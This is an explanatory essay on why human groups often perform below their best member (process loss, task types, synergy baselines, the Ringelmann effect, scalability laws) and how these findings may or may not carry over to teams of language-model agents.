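# Why human groups can be less effective than their best members, and whether AI agent teams fail the same way

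## What it means for a group to fall short of its best member

In social psychology, process loss is the part of a group's potential performance that is lost through the way its members work together. Since the 1890s, psychologists have compared groups with individuals on tasks such as pulling weights, solving puzzles and listing ideas. Groups often do better than their average member but worse than their best one. The comparison now matters for software too, because developers are building teams of AI agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task step by step and uses tools such as web search. A team usually costs more to run than a single agent, and the extra money is wasted if the team does worse than its strongest member would have done alone.

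### Potential performance and process loss

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who published it in an article and enlarged it in a 1972 book. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, objected that researchers kept running together what a group does and what it is able to do. Steiner's model separates them:

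actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

*Group size*, a doctoral dissertation by Jorgensen (1973) whose committee included Steiner, describes Steiner's model of group performance. The task's demands and the members' resources, meaning their knowledge and abilities, determine the group's potential, which is the best it could do if the resources met the demands perfectly. What the members actually do is the process, and with rare exceptions it can only lower performance below that potential.

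Groups lose performance through poor coordination and reduced motivation. Four people pulling on a rope lose coordination when they fail to pull at the same moment, and motivation when each pulls less hard because three others are pulling too. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, add the members' capability, since being in a group can change how much people are able to contribute as well as how much they are willing to.

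Researchers disagree about whether Steiner's equation should also include a term for process gains, the benefits of working together. Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, recalls watching Steiner write the equation on the board and thinking that it lacked this term, but he later concluded that the evidence gave no reason to add it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck do include it, using a formula that Hackman had published with a colleague in 1975. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If potential performance already assumes that members' contributions combine in the best possible way, a gain can come only from more effort or ability, not from good coordination.

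The equation measures how far a group falls short of its potential but doesn't explain why. An investigator works out the potential score, subtracts the actual score and calls the difference process loss. Jorgensen ran into this limit when testing the model on people who answered eight multiple-choice questions, alone or in groups of two, three, five or seven. Scores rose with group size, as the model predicted, but process losses stayed fairly constant, though Jorgensen had expected them to grow. Jorgensen concluded that the model could not reliably predict actual scores until psychologists knew more about how group size and task affect the losses.

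### Which member limits the group

Comparing a group's performance with an individual's shows little about how well the group did. In a hypothetical example from Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, people pull 100 kilograms on average when alone and groups of four pull 105, although four people ought to pull about 400. But nobody expects four climbers on one rope to go up a mountain four times as fast as one. What a group could achieve depends on how the task combines the members' work, and Steiner classified tasks on that basis.

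| Task type | How the members' work combines | Who sets the potential | What an extra member does to the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (pulling a weight, listing ideas) | The contributions add up | All members | Raises it |
| Disjunctive (solving a puzzle) | The group adopts one proposal | The best member | Raises it, by less each time |
| Conjunctive (climbing on one rope) | Every member has to succeed | The weakest member | Tends to lower it |
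| Discretionary (agreeing on an estimate) | The group chooses how to weigh the contributions | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

Whether it makes sense to judge a group against its best member therefore depends on the task. On an additive task, a group should easily beat its best member, so only matching that member would be a poor result. On a conjunctive task, the group will normally do worse than its best member even if everyone does as well as they can. Falling short of the best member is the group's own fault mainly on disjunctive tasks, and on discretionary tasks where the group was free to give that member's view all the weight.

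Steiner also asked whether a task is divisible, meaning that members can take different parts of it. Dividing the work can improve a group's performance on a conjunctive task, where the weakest member otherwise sets the limit. For example, a climbing party can do better than its weakest member would alone if the stronger climbers go ahead on the hard passages, fix ropes and help the others over.

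Even on a disjunctive task, a group needs someone to have the right answer and the other members to accept it. On some puzzles, everyone recognizes the correct solution as soon as someone states it, which psychologists call a eureka effect. On puzzles without this effect, a group may hear the right answer and choose another. A related term is the intellective task, which has a demonstrably correct answer rather than being a matter of judgment. Comparing a group with its best member has a clear meaning on intellective tasks, because the investigator can tell who was right.

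### How a group can win without helping anyone

Groups have a further advantage that owes nothing to cooperation. With more people, there is a better chance that one of them can solve the problem. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, turned this into a formula. Let p be the probability that a person drawn at random solves the problem alone. All n members of a group fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

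P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3 and n = 4, all four members fail with probability 0.7^4, or 0.24, so P is 0.76. A group of four can solve the problem about two and a half times as often as one person, even if no member helps another. A fifth member would raise P by only 0.07.

Lorge and Solomon applied the formula to a well-known experiment by the psychologist Marjorie Shaw, which others had cited as proof that interaction makes groups superior. Shaw gave three puzzles about moving objects, including a river crossing with missionaries and cannibals, to 21 individuals and five groups of four. On the first puzzle, 14% of individuals and 60% of groups succeeded, while the formula predicts 46% for groups. On the third, 10% of individuals and 40% of groups succeeded, against a prediction of 33%. Chance could explain both differences from the predictions. The formula failed only on the second puzzle,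 which three of the five groups solved but no individual did. With only five groups, these tests could hardly have detected a modest benefit from interaction, but they show that a higher success rate for groups is not by itself evidence of such a benefit.

Lorge and Solomon's second model, which matters for what "potential" means, covers puzzles with two stages. In their example, 15% of people can do both stages, 15% can do only the first, 15% can do only the second, and 55% can do neither. A group succeeds if it contains someone who can do both stages, or one specialist for each. A group of four has a 61% chance of success, of which 13 percentage points come from groups in which no member could have solved the whole puzzle alone. So a group can do better than any of its members could alone, provided the problem can be divided into parts and different members can solve different parts.

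The formula assumes that members succeed independently, which is reasonable for strangers drawn at random but doubtful for copies of one language model. In the extreme case, if a model always solves the same 30% of a set of problems and never solves the rest, four copies of it would still solve only 30%, not the 76% the formula gives.

### Four baselines and a worked example

Researchers compare a group with its average member, its best member over the whole task, its best member on each problem, or a nominal group. A nominal group is the same number of people working separately, whose results the researchers pool afterwards. The same group can do better than one of these baselines and worse than another.

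Take four people, A to D, who answer ten true-or-false questions alone. They score 8, 6, 5 and 5, and at least one of them is right on every question. They then meet, discuss the questions and hand in a joint answer sheet, which scores 7. One way for this to happen is that they go with the majority each time:

| Questions | A | B | C | D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right |
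| 2–3 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4–5 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 6–7 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 8–9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The group has done better than its average member, who scores 6. Psychologists call this weak synergy. Strong synergy compares the group with its best member, A, whose score of 8 the group did not reach. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, a study of how groups decide, traces the distinction to the psychologist James Larson. Definitions differ on whether a group score of exactly 8 would count as strong synergy. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* requires the group to exceed its best member, while *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents in open discussion,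 counts matching the best member as enough.

The group falls much further short when it is judged problem by problem. At least one member had the right answer to each of the ten questions, so a group that always picked the right person would have scored 10, the at-least-one-correct score. To reach it, the group would have had to follow A on questions 8 and 9, switch to B on question 10, and pick a correct member on each of the others. Pappu and colleagues express shortfalls as a fraction of the expert's score. The group falls short of A by 1 in 8, or 12.5%, and of the at-least-one-correct score by 3 in 10, or 30%. On benchmark questions, Pappu and colleagues use the harsher standard, defining the expert anew for each problem.

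The nominal group needs a rule for combining its members' work. For lists of ideas, the investigator merges the lists and removes duplicates. For test answers, the obvious rule is a majority vote, and the last column of the table gives its result. Four people who never met would also have scored 7, so by this baseline the discussion neither helped nor hurt. The group scored lower than A because it gave each member's answers the same weight. According to Hackman, nominal groups usually beat groups that really meet, but how often they do has to be judged from the experiments on human groups.

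The at-least-one-correct score also has a weakness, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. If four people guess blindly at a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 68% of the time, but nobody could know which one. A group can therefore fall short of this score without ignoring anything its members knew.

Picking the best member after the test also tends to overstate that member's ability, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose four people each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. On a ten-question test, each has an expected score of 6, but the highest of the four scores will average about 7.5. On a new test, the top scorer would again have an expected score of 6. If the group scored 7, it would seem to have fallen short of its best member, even though all four are equally able. The effect is smaller on longer tests. Over 100 questions,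 the top score would average about 65, only five points above the expected 60. Investigators can avoid the problem by choosing the best member on one set of questions and comparing that member with the group on another. Without that step, A's 8 out of 10 probably overstates A's ability somewhat, and therefore the group's shortfall too.

### What an agent team is

An agent team consists of two or more language-model agents that exchange messages or share the work on a task. Each agent has its own context, which is the text the model can use when it produces its next step. An agent can use another agent's finding only if that finding reaches its own context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single agents from teams by the number of places where reasoning happens. An agent that searches the web, criticizes its own draft and revises it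 still counts as a single agent, because it does all of this in one loop with one memory.

The simplest team is a vote, in which several agents answer the same question separately and the most common answer wins. This is the software equivalent of a nominal group. Some versions weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighted voting did slightly better than plain voting after the researchers calibrated the weights by adjusting the stated confidence to match how often the agents are right.

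In a debate, the agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A vote usually decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (2025) points out that an investigator can therefore measure the value of debate by also counting the votes for the initial answers and checking whether the discussion improved the result.

Free discussion has no fixed structure. In the experiments of Pappu and colleagues, four agents of equal status, with no assigned roles, talk for four rounds in a random speaking order. The agents state their opinions privately before the discussion, and the team's answer is the majority view afterward. Free discussion is the closest of these forms to a human committee, and the agents have to work out for themselves whom to believe.

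Much practical software uses a lead agent instead. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this works. The lead agent plans the job, hands bounded parts to subagents and assembles what they return. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a condensed result, which keeps the lead agent's context free for the main task. The weak point is the same condensing. If one subagent finds a security flaw that matters to another's work, the news has to travel through the lead agent, and after several handoffs such details often disappear. Anthropic nevertheless recommends this form as the starting point for most uses. The guide also covers looser arrangements, such as a shared store of findings that all agents read and write with nobody in charge. (It reserves the phrase "agent teams" for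 one arrangement, in which long-lived workers take tasks from a common queue. The wider sense is the more useful one here.)

Steiner's task types apply fairly well to these forms. A team that votes on one answer is handling a disjunctive task by giving every member equal weight. A lead agent treats the job as divisible, and the job is also conjunctive if the final product needs every part to be right. If four subagents each get their part right 90% of the time, all four will succeed only 66% of the time, assuming their errors are independent and nobody checks the parts.

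The baselines are also easier to measure for agents than for people. A person who has solved a puzzle alone remembers it when joining the group. A developer can give the same model the same problem as often as needed, alone or in a team, and the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. But four agents that talk at length use far more computation than one, so a fair test may need to give the single agent the same amount.

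### When a human failure carries over to agents

Whether a human group failure transfers to agent teams depends on three separate questions: whether the outcome is the same, whether the same behaviour produces it, and whether that behaviour has the same cause. An agent team's scoring below its best member is not enough to show that it fails the way human groups do.

An agent team can fall short in the same way as a human group, and behave similarly, for a different reason. In social loafing, people put in less effort in a group because nobody can tell what each of them contributed. Suppose that four agents working together produce less than four times what one agent produces, and that each runs fewer searches than it would alone. This resembles social loafing, but the cause may be a limit on steps. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the team as a whole gets the same number of steps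 as a single agent, so each member gets fewer and may stop early because it has run out.

This difference affects which remedy works. A manager who suspects loafing can make each person's contribution visible. Doing this for the four agents would not change their allowance, while a larger allowance would fix the problem immediately. So anyone who wants to apply a century of research on human groups to agent teams needs to know what causes the failures, which cannot be inferred from similar scores or similar-looking transcripts.

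Causes are hard to observe directly, in people or in models, but remedies can provide evidence about them. If a remedy works on human groups by removing a particular cause, and it also works on agent teams, that is some evidence that both share the cause. The evidence is stronger when the remedy is more specific to that cause. Suppose making contributions visible would help an agent team with probability 0.8 if the team suffers from the human cause, and with probability 0.2 if it does not. Then a success multiplies the odds of a shared cause by four, and a failure divides them by four. By contrast, adding a second agent to check the work would probably help whatever the cause of the errors, so its success would be almost no evidence about which cause was at work.

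Human groups often match their expert once someone tells them who the expert is, which suggests that they had fallen short because they didn't know. Pappu and colleagues gave agent teams the same information, but the teams still fell short of their expert, so not knowing who the expert was cannot fully explain the agent teams' failure.

Even a specific remedy can work for an unexpected reason. Telling each member to sign its part, for example, may lead to more careful work simply because signed work tends to be careful in the human writing that language models learn from. An investigator therefore has to examine how the remedy changed the team's work. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does this with simulated teams of people and AI. It compares ordinary teams, the largest of which scored below a single agent, with teams that follow structures taken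 from research on human groups. It measures whether performance recovers, and also tracks who takes the initiative and whether evidence passes from one member to the next.

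## How often human groups fall short

In 1982, Gayle Hill reviewed decades of experiments on many different tasks and found that groups generally did better than the average individual but often worse than the best one. The experiments compared groups with a single individual, the most competent of several people who worked alone, the pooled answers of those people, or the prediction of a mathematical model. Hill concentrated on experiments that assigned people at random to work alone or together, since people who choose to join a group may differ from people who don't. Hill concluded that the research supported Steiner's theory of process loss, but also found some evidence of process gain.

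Experimenters estimate how well a group's best member would do alone in one of two ways. Some test every member before the group meets and take the top score. This shows how able that particular group is, but it also gives the members practice, because they then answer the same questions again as a group. Others compare a group of four with the best of four different people who worked alone. This avoids the practice effect, but the comparison is informative only when averaged over many groups, because any one group may contain abler people than the four outsiders.

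### Ranking items for survival on the moon

A popular task in this research is the NASA moon exercise. People imagine they have crash-landed on the moon and rank 15 items, such as oxygen tanks, a star map and matches, by how much each would help them survive. The experimenter compares their ranking with one from NASA's experts and adds up the differences in rank. Scores range from 0 for a perfect ranking to 112 for a completely reversed one.

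Philip Yetton and Preston Bottger used the exercise in *Individual Versus Group Problem Solving* (1982) to test what they called a best-member strategy, in which a group picks its ablest member and submits that person's ranking instead of negotiating a joint one. A discussion takes several people's time, so it should produce a better ranking than this strategy does. Their groups generally did no better than their best members.

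For a doctoral thesis, *Group composition and performance*, Bottger gave the same exercise to 400 people, some of whom worked in 70 groups. Performance rose with the logarithm of group size, so going from two members to four helped about as much as going from four to eight. It rose faster with size when members were more able. Training people individually also improved their groups' results, which fits Bottger's main argument that researchers had paid too much attention to how members interact and too little to how good they are at the task.

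A later experiment allows a rough estimate of how often groups fall short on this exercise. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 333 students ranked the items alone and then in groups of about four. Each group received a strong-synergy score, which is positive when the group's overall ranking is better than its best member's. In two of the conditions, groups chose their own way of deciding, and their average scores were −2.5 and −1.4. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9. If they followed a bell curve, somewhat over 40% of these groups beat their best member. Falling short was therefore slightly more common, and the typical shortfall was small.

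In the same experiment, the result differed with the instructions. Some groups learned from an analogous case, rather than from a direct order, that they should identify their best member. These groups scored 3.1 on average, and by the same method, about 62% of them did better than their best member.

### Course teams that beat their best student

*A Realistic Test of Individual Versus Group Consensus Decision Making* (Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black, 1989) reported a very different result from university classrooms. Students answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions alone, then immediately took the same test again as a team. Both scores counted towards their course grade. The researchers compared each team's total score across the tests with its best member's total. Of the 222 teams, 215 (97%) did better than their best member.

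Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that total scores were the wrong measure of the benefit of working together. Suppose three students each get seven out of ten questions right, but the first misses questions 1 to 3, the second misses 4 to 6 and the third misses 7 to 9. If their team gets nine right, it beats its best member by two points, without anyone needing to work out anything new in discussion. But at least two students knew the answer to each question, so a simple majority vote would have scored ten, one point more than the team did.

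Tindale and Larson therefore went back to the individual questions. They compared the teams with the at-least-one-correct score, which assumes that a team answers a question correctly whenever at least one member did so alone. Psychologists call this assumption "truth wins". The teams never reached that score. In 1995, Mark Stasson and Scott Bradshaw also found that groups outperformed their best member on total scores but not on individual questions.

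Michaelsen's side replied in an article subtitled "How You Frame the Question Determines What You Find". Tindale and Larson answered with "It's Not How You Frame the Question, It's How You Interpret the Results". The two sides agreed on the scores but disagreed about what they showed. The total score is what matters to a teacher deciding whether to trust a team's answers or the top student's, and the team was the better choice in nearly every case. But the total is a poor guide for a psychologist who wants to know whether discussion adds anything to what the members already knew, because pooling different people's knowledge raises it automatically.

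Majority voting alone can put a team slightly ahead of its best member on average. Suppose five students each have a 75% chance of answering any question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right 90% of the time. On a 20-question test, the vote would average 17.9 correct answers, while the highest of the five individual scores would average 17.2. But voting alone would put the team ahead less often than the 97% seen in the course teams, so those teams probably did more than vote.

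The teams were also seeing each question for the second time, an advantage the best student lacked when working alone. Having the top students retake the test alone would have shown how much this mattered.

Tindale and Larson's standard, however, is hard for groups to meet because it counts members' lucky guesses, which are common on true-or-false questions. The question-by-question analysis therefore shows that the teams lost some of their members' correct answers, but it overstates how many they could have kept.

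### Answers that anyone can check

It is easier to pick the right member when that member can prove the answer. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues used a task with this property in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, which is possible in about 3.6 million ways. The solvers have to find the code in as few trials as they can. On each trial they do the following:

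1. They propose an equation in letters, such as A + B.
2. The experimenter gives the answer, also in letters.
3. They propose a hypothesis, such as E = 1.
4. The experimenter tells them whether it is correct.

Suppose the answer to A + B is EC. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so E must be 1. A longer equation can reveal more. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so if a solver proposes A + B + C + D + E + F + G + H + I + J and the answer is JF, then J is 4 and F is 5. If the answer to J + F is then D, D is 9.

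A member who sees the trick with the ten letters can explain it in one sentence, and anyone who can add will accept it. Arithmetic mistakes are just as easy to correct. If the group still gets something wrong, the experimenter's feedback on its hypothesis reveals the error before the next trial.

Groups of three, four and five people needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Pairs took more trials than the larger groups, and groups of three did as well as groups of five. Laughlin and colleagues concluded that three people are both necessary and sufficient to beat the best individuals on problems of this kind. However, each trial takes more total working time for a group of three than for one person, so a group that solves the code in fewer trials may still use more hours of labour.

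Laughlin had earlier worked out, with a colleague named Ellis, what makes an answer demonstrable. In a 1986 article they gave four conditions. The group members have to share a system for reasoning about the problem, such as arithmetic. There has to be enough information to solve it. The members who don't have the answer must be able to recognize it when someone explains it. And the member who does have it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain. Here is roughly how the three tasks compare:

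| Condition | Letters-to-numbers | Course exam | Moon exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared system of reasoning | Arithmetic | The course material, as far as each student has learned it | Bits of general science |
| Enough information | Yes, after a few trials | Only if someone remembers it | Not for a full ranking |
| Others recognize the answer | Nearly always | Sometimes | For a few items |
| The solver can prove it | Yes | Often not without the textbook | Rarely |

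Even when a task has a correct answer, the member who knows it may therefore be unable to prove it to the others. In the moon exercise, which has a correct ranking, a member who knows that matches won't burn without oxygen can convince the others to rank the matches last, but can't prove in the same way that a star map is worth more than food. Exam questions fall in between, since a student who remembers the right answer may have no better argument for it than one who misremembers.

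### One task at five levels of difficulty

The studies so far differ in many ways besides demonstrability, so it is hard to say what caused the different results. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) kept the task the same and varied only its complexity. Participants assigned imaginary students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and participants aimed to maximize the total value without breaking rules such as "Students A and B may not share a room or be in adjacent rooms".

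The researchers made the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules. The number of possible assignments grows quickly with more students and rooms. Ignoring the rules, there are 4,096 ways to assign six students to four rooms and about 1.7 million ways to assign eight students to six rooms. The rules also make the decisions depend on each other, since moving one student may force the solver to move two others.

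*The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs, and first measured each person's skill by having everyone do five room assignments alone. In the second phase, 828 of them did five new assignments, ranging from very low to very high complexity, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers sorted people into blocks by skill and by a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, then randomly assigned them within each block to work alone or in a group of three. This produced usable data from 196 groups and 234 individuals. Group members could send each other text messages and move different students at the same time.

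The 2021 article compared the groups with nominal groups of people who had worked alone. The real groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient (in score relative to time taken) than the most efficient one on complex assignments, but not on simple ones. The real groups' solutions were better than those of most individuals, but no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals.

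Whether these groups beat their best member depends on what "best" means, because the fastest, the most efficient and the highest-scoring members may be different people. Suppose the highest scorer reaches 96% of the maximum in eight minutes, and a group of three reaches 94% in five. The group gains 18.8 percentage points per minute against the individual's 12, and is the better choice if someone is waiting for the answer. But its members have used 15 minutes of working time between them, so the group gains only 6.3 points per person-minute. The researchers' measure of efficiency counts minutes on the clock. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the choice depends on whether a manager wants the best possible score or something close to it sooner.

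MIT Sloan (2021), where Abdullah Almaatouq works, gives a simple explanation for the effect of complexity. A group loses a roughly fixed amount of effort by working together, because its members spend time talking and may not all try equally hard. The benefit of splitting up the work grows with the size of the problem, so it outweighs this loss only on large problems. The later analysis of the same experiment adds that the members' average skill predicted a group's performance better than all the other attributes combined, including diversity of skill and the ability to read emotions.

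A smaller study with the same kind of task seems to contradict that finding. In *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), 85 people, most of them students, assigned rooms either alone or in groups of three that talked over video. On the easy version, groups scored 100% of the maximum and individuals 94%. On the hard version, groups scored 90% and individuals 94%. Nederhand and colleagues concluded that group work helps on easy problems and hurts on hard ones, the reverse of the earlier result.

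That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The difference on the hard version was not statistically significant (p = 0.052), and the analysis counted 21 participants as 21 separate results although they formed only seven groups. The study also compared groups with average individuals and did not record time, the measure on which groups in the larger experiment had done best. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that complexity helps groups under all conditions. In the video groups, one person shared a screen while the others watched, whereas members of the chat groups could all move students at once. If the benefit on complex problems comes from working in parallel, groups in which only one member can act should not show it.

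### Twenty tasks in one experiment

A single task, even a carefully varied one, can't show how often groups fall short in general. In *The Task Space*, published in *Management Science*, Xinlan Emily Hu, Watts, Almaatouq and two colleagues compared groups with individuals on 20 tasks. They started with 102 tasks from earlier research and described each by 24 features, such as whether it has a correct answer, whether people can divide it up and how much creative thinking it needs. A panel of 121 online workers rated nearly all the features. The researchers then chose 20 varied tasks, built each at three levels of complexity, and assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six.

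The groups did better than a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than the best individual on only five. Across the 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size, groups beat the average individual in 93% and the best individual in 26%. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

These are the most systematic figures on the question, and they support the usual summary that groups do better than their average member but worse than their best. The best individual here is whoever scored highest on each task among three or six people who did it alone. Because that person is picked after the fact, part of their lead is luck, so the baseline is somewhat too strict, especially for groups of six.

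Some of the five successes, however, met only a low standard. When asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, which counts as a success. But listing ideas is an additive task in Steiner's sense, so three people should produce closer to three times as many, and six people closer to six times as many. *The Task Space* acknowledges that a group can have an advantage over one person here without being worth the extra people. Groups that beat their best individual may therefore still have fallen well short of their potential.

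A standard classification of tasks did not explain the results. It counts both forming words from letters and writing advertisements as generating ideas, yet groups beat the best individual at forming words but not at writing advertisements. Anyone can see whether a string of letters is an English word, so each member can add words to the list without discussion. It is hard to tell whether a slogan will attract customers, and the groups spent their time debating it.

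The researchers next tried to predict the results from the 24 features. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks and tested it on the other five. Its typical error in predicting how groups would compare with the best individual was 0.28, against 0.37 for a model that used only the standard task types, a reduction of about 43% in squared error. That second model did no better than one that ignored the task. Five tasks are a small test, and the model based on the 24 features leaves much unexplained.

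The most important feature was whether the task had an answer that people could show to be correct. When the researchers scrambled this information, the model's error rose by about 20% for comparisons with the best individual. Scrambling the ratings of creative thinking raised it by a little over 10%, and scrambling whether the work could be divided raised it by about 5%. All three features favoured groups, while uncertainty about whether a solution would work counted against them. Groups did especially well at solving anagrams and especially badly at a moral dilemma.

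The result for creativity doesn't contradict earlier brainstorming experiments, which found that groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. Those experiments compared a group's output with the combined output of everyone working alone, while this one compared it with a single person's.

Complexity had no consistent effect. On room assignment, groups' advantage over the average individual grew as the problem became harder, but groups did not beat the best individual's score. Both results agree with the 2021 experiment. On a task based on the game Whac-a-Mole, where players hit targets as they appear, groups did worse relative to individuals on harder versions. The explanation that group work has fixed drawbacks and growing benefits may apply only where extra complexity gives members more work to divide.

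### When to expect a shortfall

A group is most likely to do worse than its best member when that member can't prove their answer is right. The individual experiments and the comparison across tasks both fit this pattern. Groups beat the best individuals at cracking number codes, where one line of arithmetic can show who is right, and tended to do slightly worse than them on the moon exercise, where no such proof exists. The course teams scored higher than their best student, but they too failed to use some correct answers that a member had.

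Demonstrability probably causes part of the difference, because when members can check answers, they can tell which one to adopt. The evidence is indirect, however. Hu and colleagues assigned people to tasks at random but could not assign features to tasks, and tasks with checkable answers differ from the others in many ways. A more direct test would keep the task the same and vary only whether members can check an answer, for example by giving half of the groups a dictionary in a word-forming task.

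Dividing the work also helps, particularly when speed matters. A group should do worse than its best member on a problem small enough for one person to hold in mind, because the others have little to add and discussion takes time. On a large problem with separable parts, the group may finish sooner than anyone could alone, even if the best member's solution would be slightly better.

It is uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Nearly all the participants were students or online workers, and experimenters put most of the groups together for an hour or less. The Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, points out that laboratory studies have mostly used very simple tasks, and so may have exaggerated process losses and missed some of the gains. The results from the course teams are consistent with this, since their members had a grade at stake and the teams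 did far better relative to their best members than most groups in experiments do. But the teams also saw the questions a second time, and the method of counting was lenient, so their success can't all be attributed to their being more realistic groups.

Other differences point the opposite way. According to *The Task Space*, laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, and need hardly any training. Work in organizations tends to need specialists and to be part of longer projects. A team therefore has more to gain from combining its members' knowledge, but the other members also find it harder to check what a specialist tells them. Many decisions at work, such as whom to hire or which product to launch, resemble the advertisement task more than the anagrams, and the answer may not be known for years, if ever.

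The gap between members may also be wider at work. Among students of similar ability, the best member of a group is often only a little better than the rest, so averaging everyone's opinion loses little. If one member has twenty years of experience and the others have none, averaging could make the group's answer much worse than that member's own. Companies don't usually have each team member do the whole project alone first, so researchers can rarely compare a team's score directly with its best member's.

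## The cost of coordinating as a team grows

As a team grows, each member may contribute less even if everyone tries as hard as before, because the members have to coordinate their work. The oldest measurements come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who recorded in the 1880s how hard people could push or pull a load. He mainly wanted to compare ways of moving the load, and group size was a side question. For decades, psychologists knew his results only from a 1927 German summary and did not know where the original report was (Kravitz and Martin, *Ringelmann rediscovered*, 1986).

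### Pulling on a rope

Ringelmann's workers pulled 63 kilograms on average when alone, and groups of three pulled 160, according to Latane (1979). Pulling a rope is an additive task, so three people who lost nothing by working together would have pulled 189 kilograms. They reached 85% of that. The 1927 summary also gives percentages for pairs and for groups of eight, from which the total pull follows:

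| People pulling | Pull per person, compared with pulling alone | Total, in units of one person's pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 85% | 2.55 |
| 8 | 49% | 3.92 |

Eight people together pulled about as hard as four would have at their full solo strength. Larger groups still pulled harder in total, but as the group grew from three to eight, each added person contributed on average only about a quarter of one person's solo pull.

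Ringelmann blamed poor coordination, but recognized that people might also have been trying less hard. A group's total pull isn't enough to separate these two causes. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues found a way to do so in *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974).

They first repeated the original experiment with better equipment. Male students, divided into 17 groups of six, pulled alone and in every group size from two to six. Footrests kept them from slipping, a crank held the rope taut so that nobody had to lift it, and an electronic gauge measured the pull. Output per person fell to 91% of the solo level in pairs and 82% in groups of three, but then almost levelled off, reaching 78% in groups of six.

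In the second experiment, 36 other students each believed they were pulling with up to five partners, who were really the experimenters' assistants. Each student stood blindfolded at the front of the rope, supposedly to test the effect of not seeing. The assistants behind swayed the rope an inch or two and made sounds of exertion, but didn't pull. None of the students suspected this. Because only the student was pulling, poor coordination couldn't reduce the force, so any loss had to come from reduced effort. The students pulled at 85% of their solo strength when they believed they had two partners and at 86% when they believed they had five.

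Comparing the two experiments gives a rough size for each cause. If the losses multiply, the 78% in real groups of six is 86% for effort times about 91% for coordination, and the 82% in groups of three is 85% times about 96%. Social loafing therefore reduced performance more than poor coordination did at both sizes. However, the loss of effort stopped growing after the second partner, while the loss from poor coordination seems to have kept growing, from about 4% to 9%. That growth is uncertain because it is based on small differences between two sets of students, and the real groups of three to six did not differ significantly from one another.

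The equipment probably also made coordination easier than it was for Ringelmann's workers. People can interfere with one another in more ways when they slip, pull at different angles or have to hold up a heavy rope.

### Links, bottlenecks and late projects

Ingham and colleagues expected coordination to get harder in larger groups because there are more links between members. In a group of n people, each can form a pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying gives n(n − 1), which counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

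n(n − 1)/2

A group of four has 6 pairs of members, a group of eight has 28, and a group of 80 has 3,160. If every pair has to keep in touch, each member spends more time on it as the group grows.

Large organizations avoid most of these links by sending information through a manager. A manager with 79 subordinates needs only 79 links, but has to handle all the messages. Reading one five-minute report from each subordinate would take the manager over six and a half hours.

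A different limit applies even if communication costs nothing. Some parts of a job have to happen one after another, and extra workers can't speed those up. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about processors in 1967. If f is the fraction of a job that workers can divide among themselves, then n workers finish it faster than one by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine hours of a ten-hour job are divisible, f is 0.9. Ten workers need one hour for the indivisible part and 0.9 hours for the rest, so they finish in 1.9 hours, 5.3 times as fast as one worker. A hundred workers would be 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers could be more than ten times as fast. If only half the job were divisible, the limit would be twice as fast.

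Under Amdahl's law an extra worker never does any harm. To explain why a team might slow down as it grows, the formula needs a cost for every pair. Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, proposed one known as the Universal Scalability Law:

S = n / (1 + a(n − 1) + b·n(n − 1))

Here a is the fraction of the work that can't be divided, and b is the extra work of keeping two workers consistent with each other. Setting b to zero gives Amdahl's law again. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, speed peaks at nine or ten workers, who are 3.6 times as fast as one. Twenty workers are only 3.0 times as fast, even though they all work as hard as they can.

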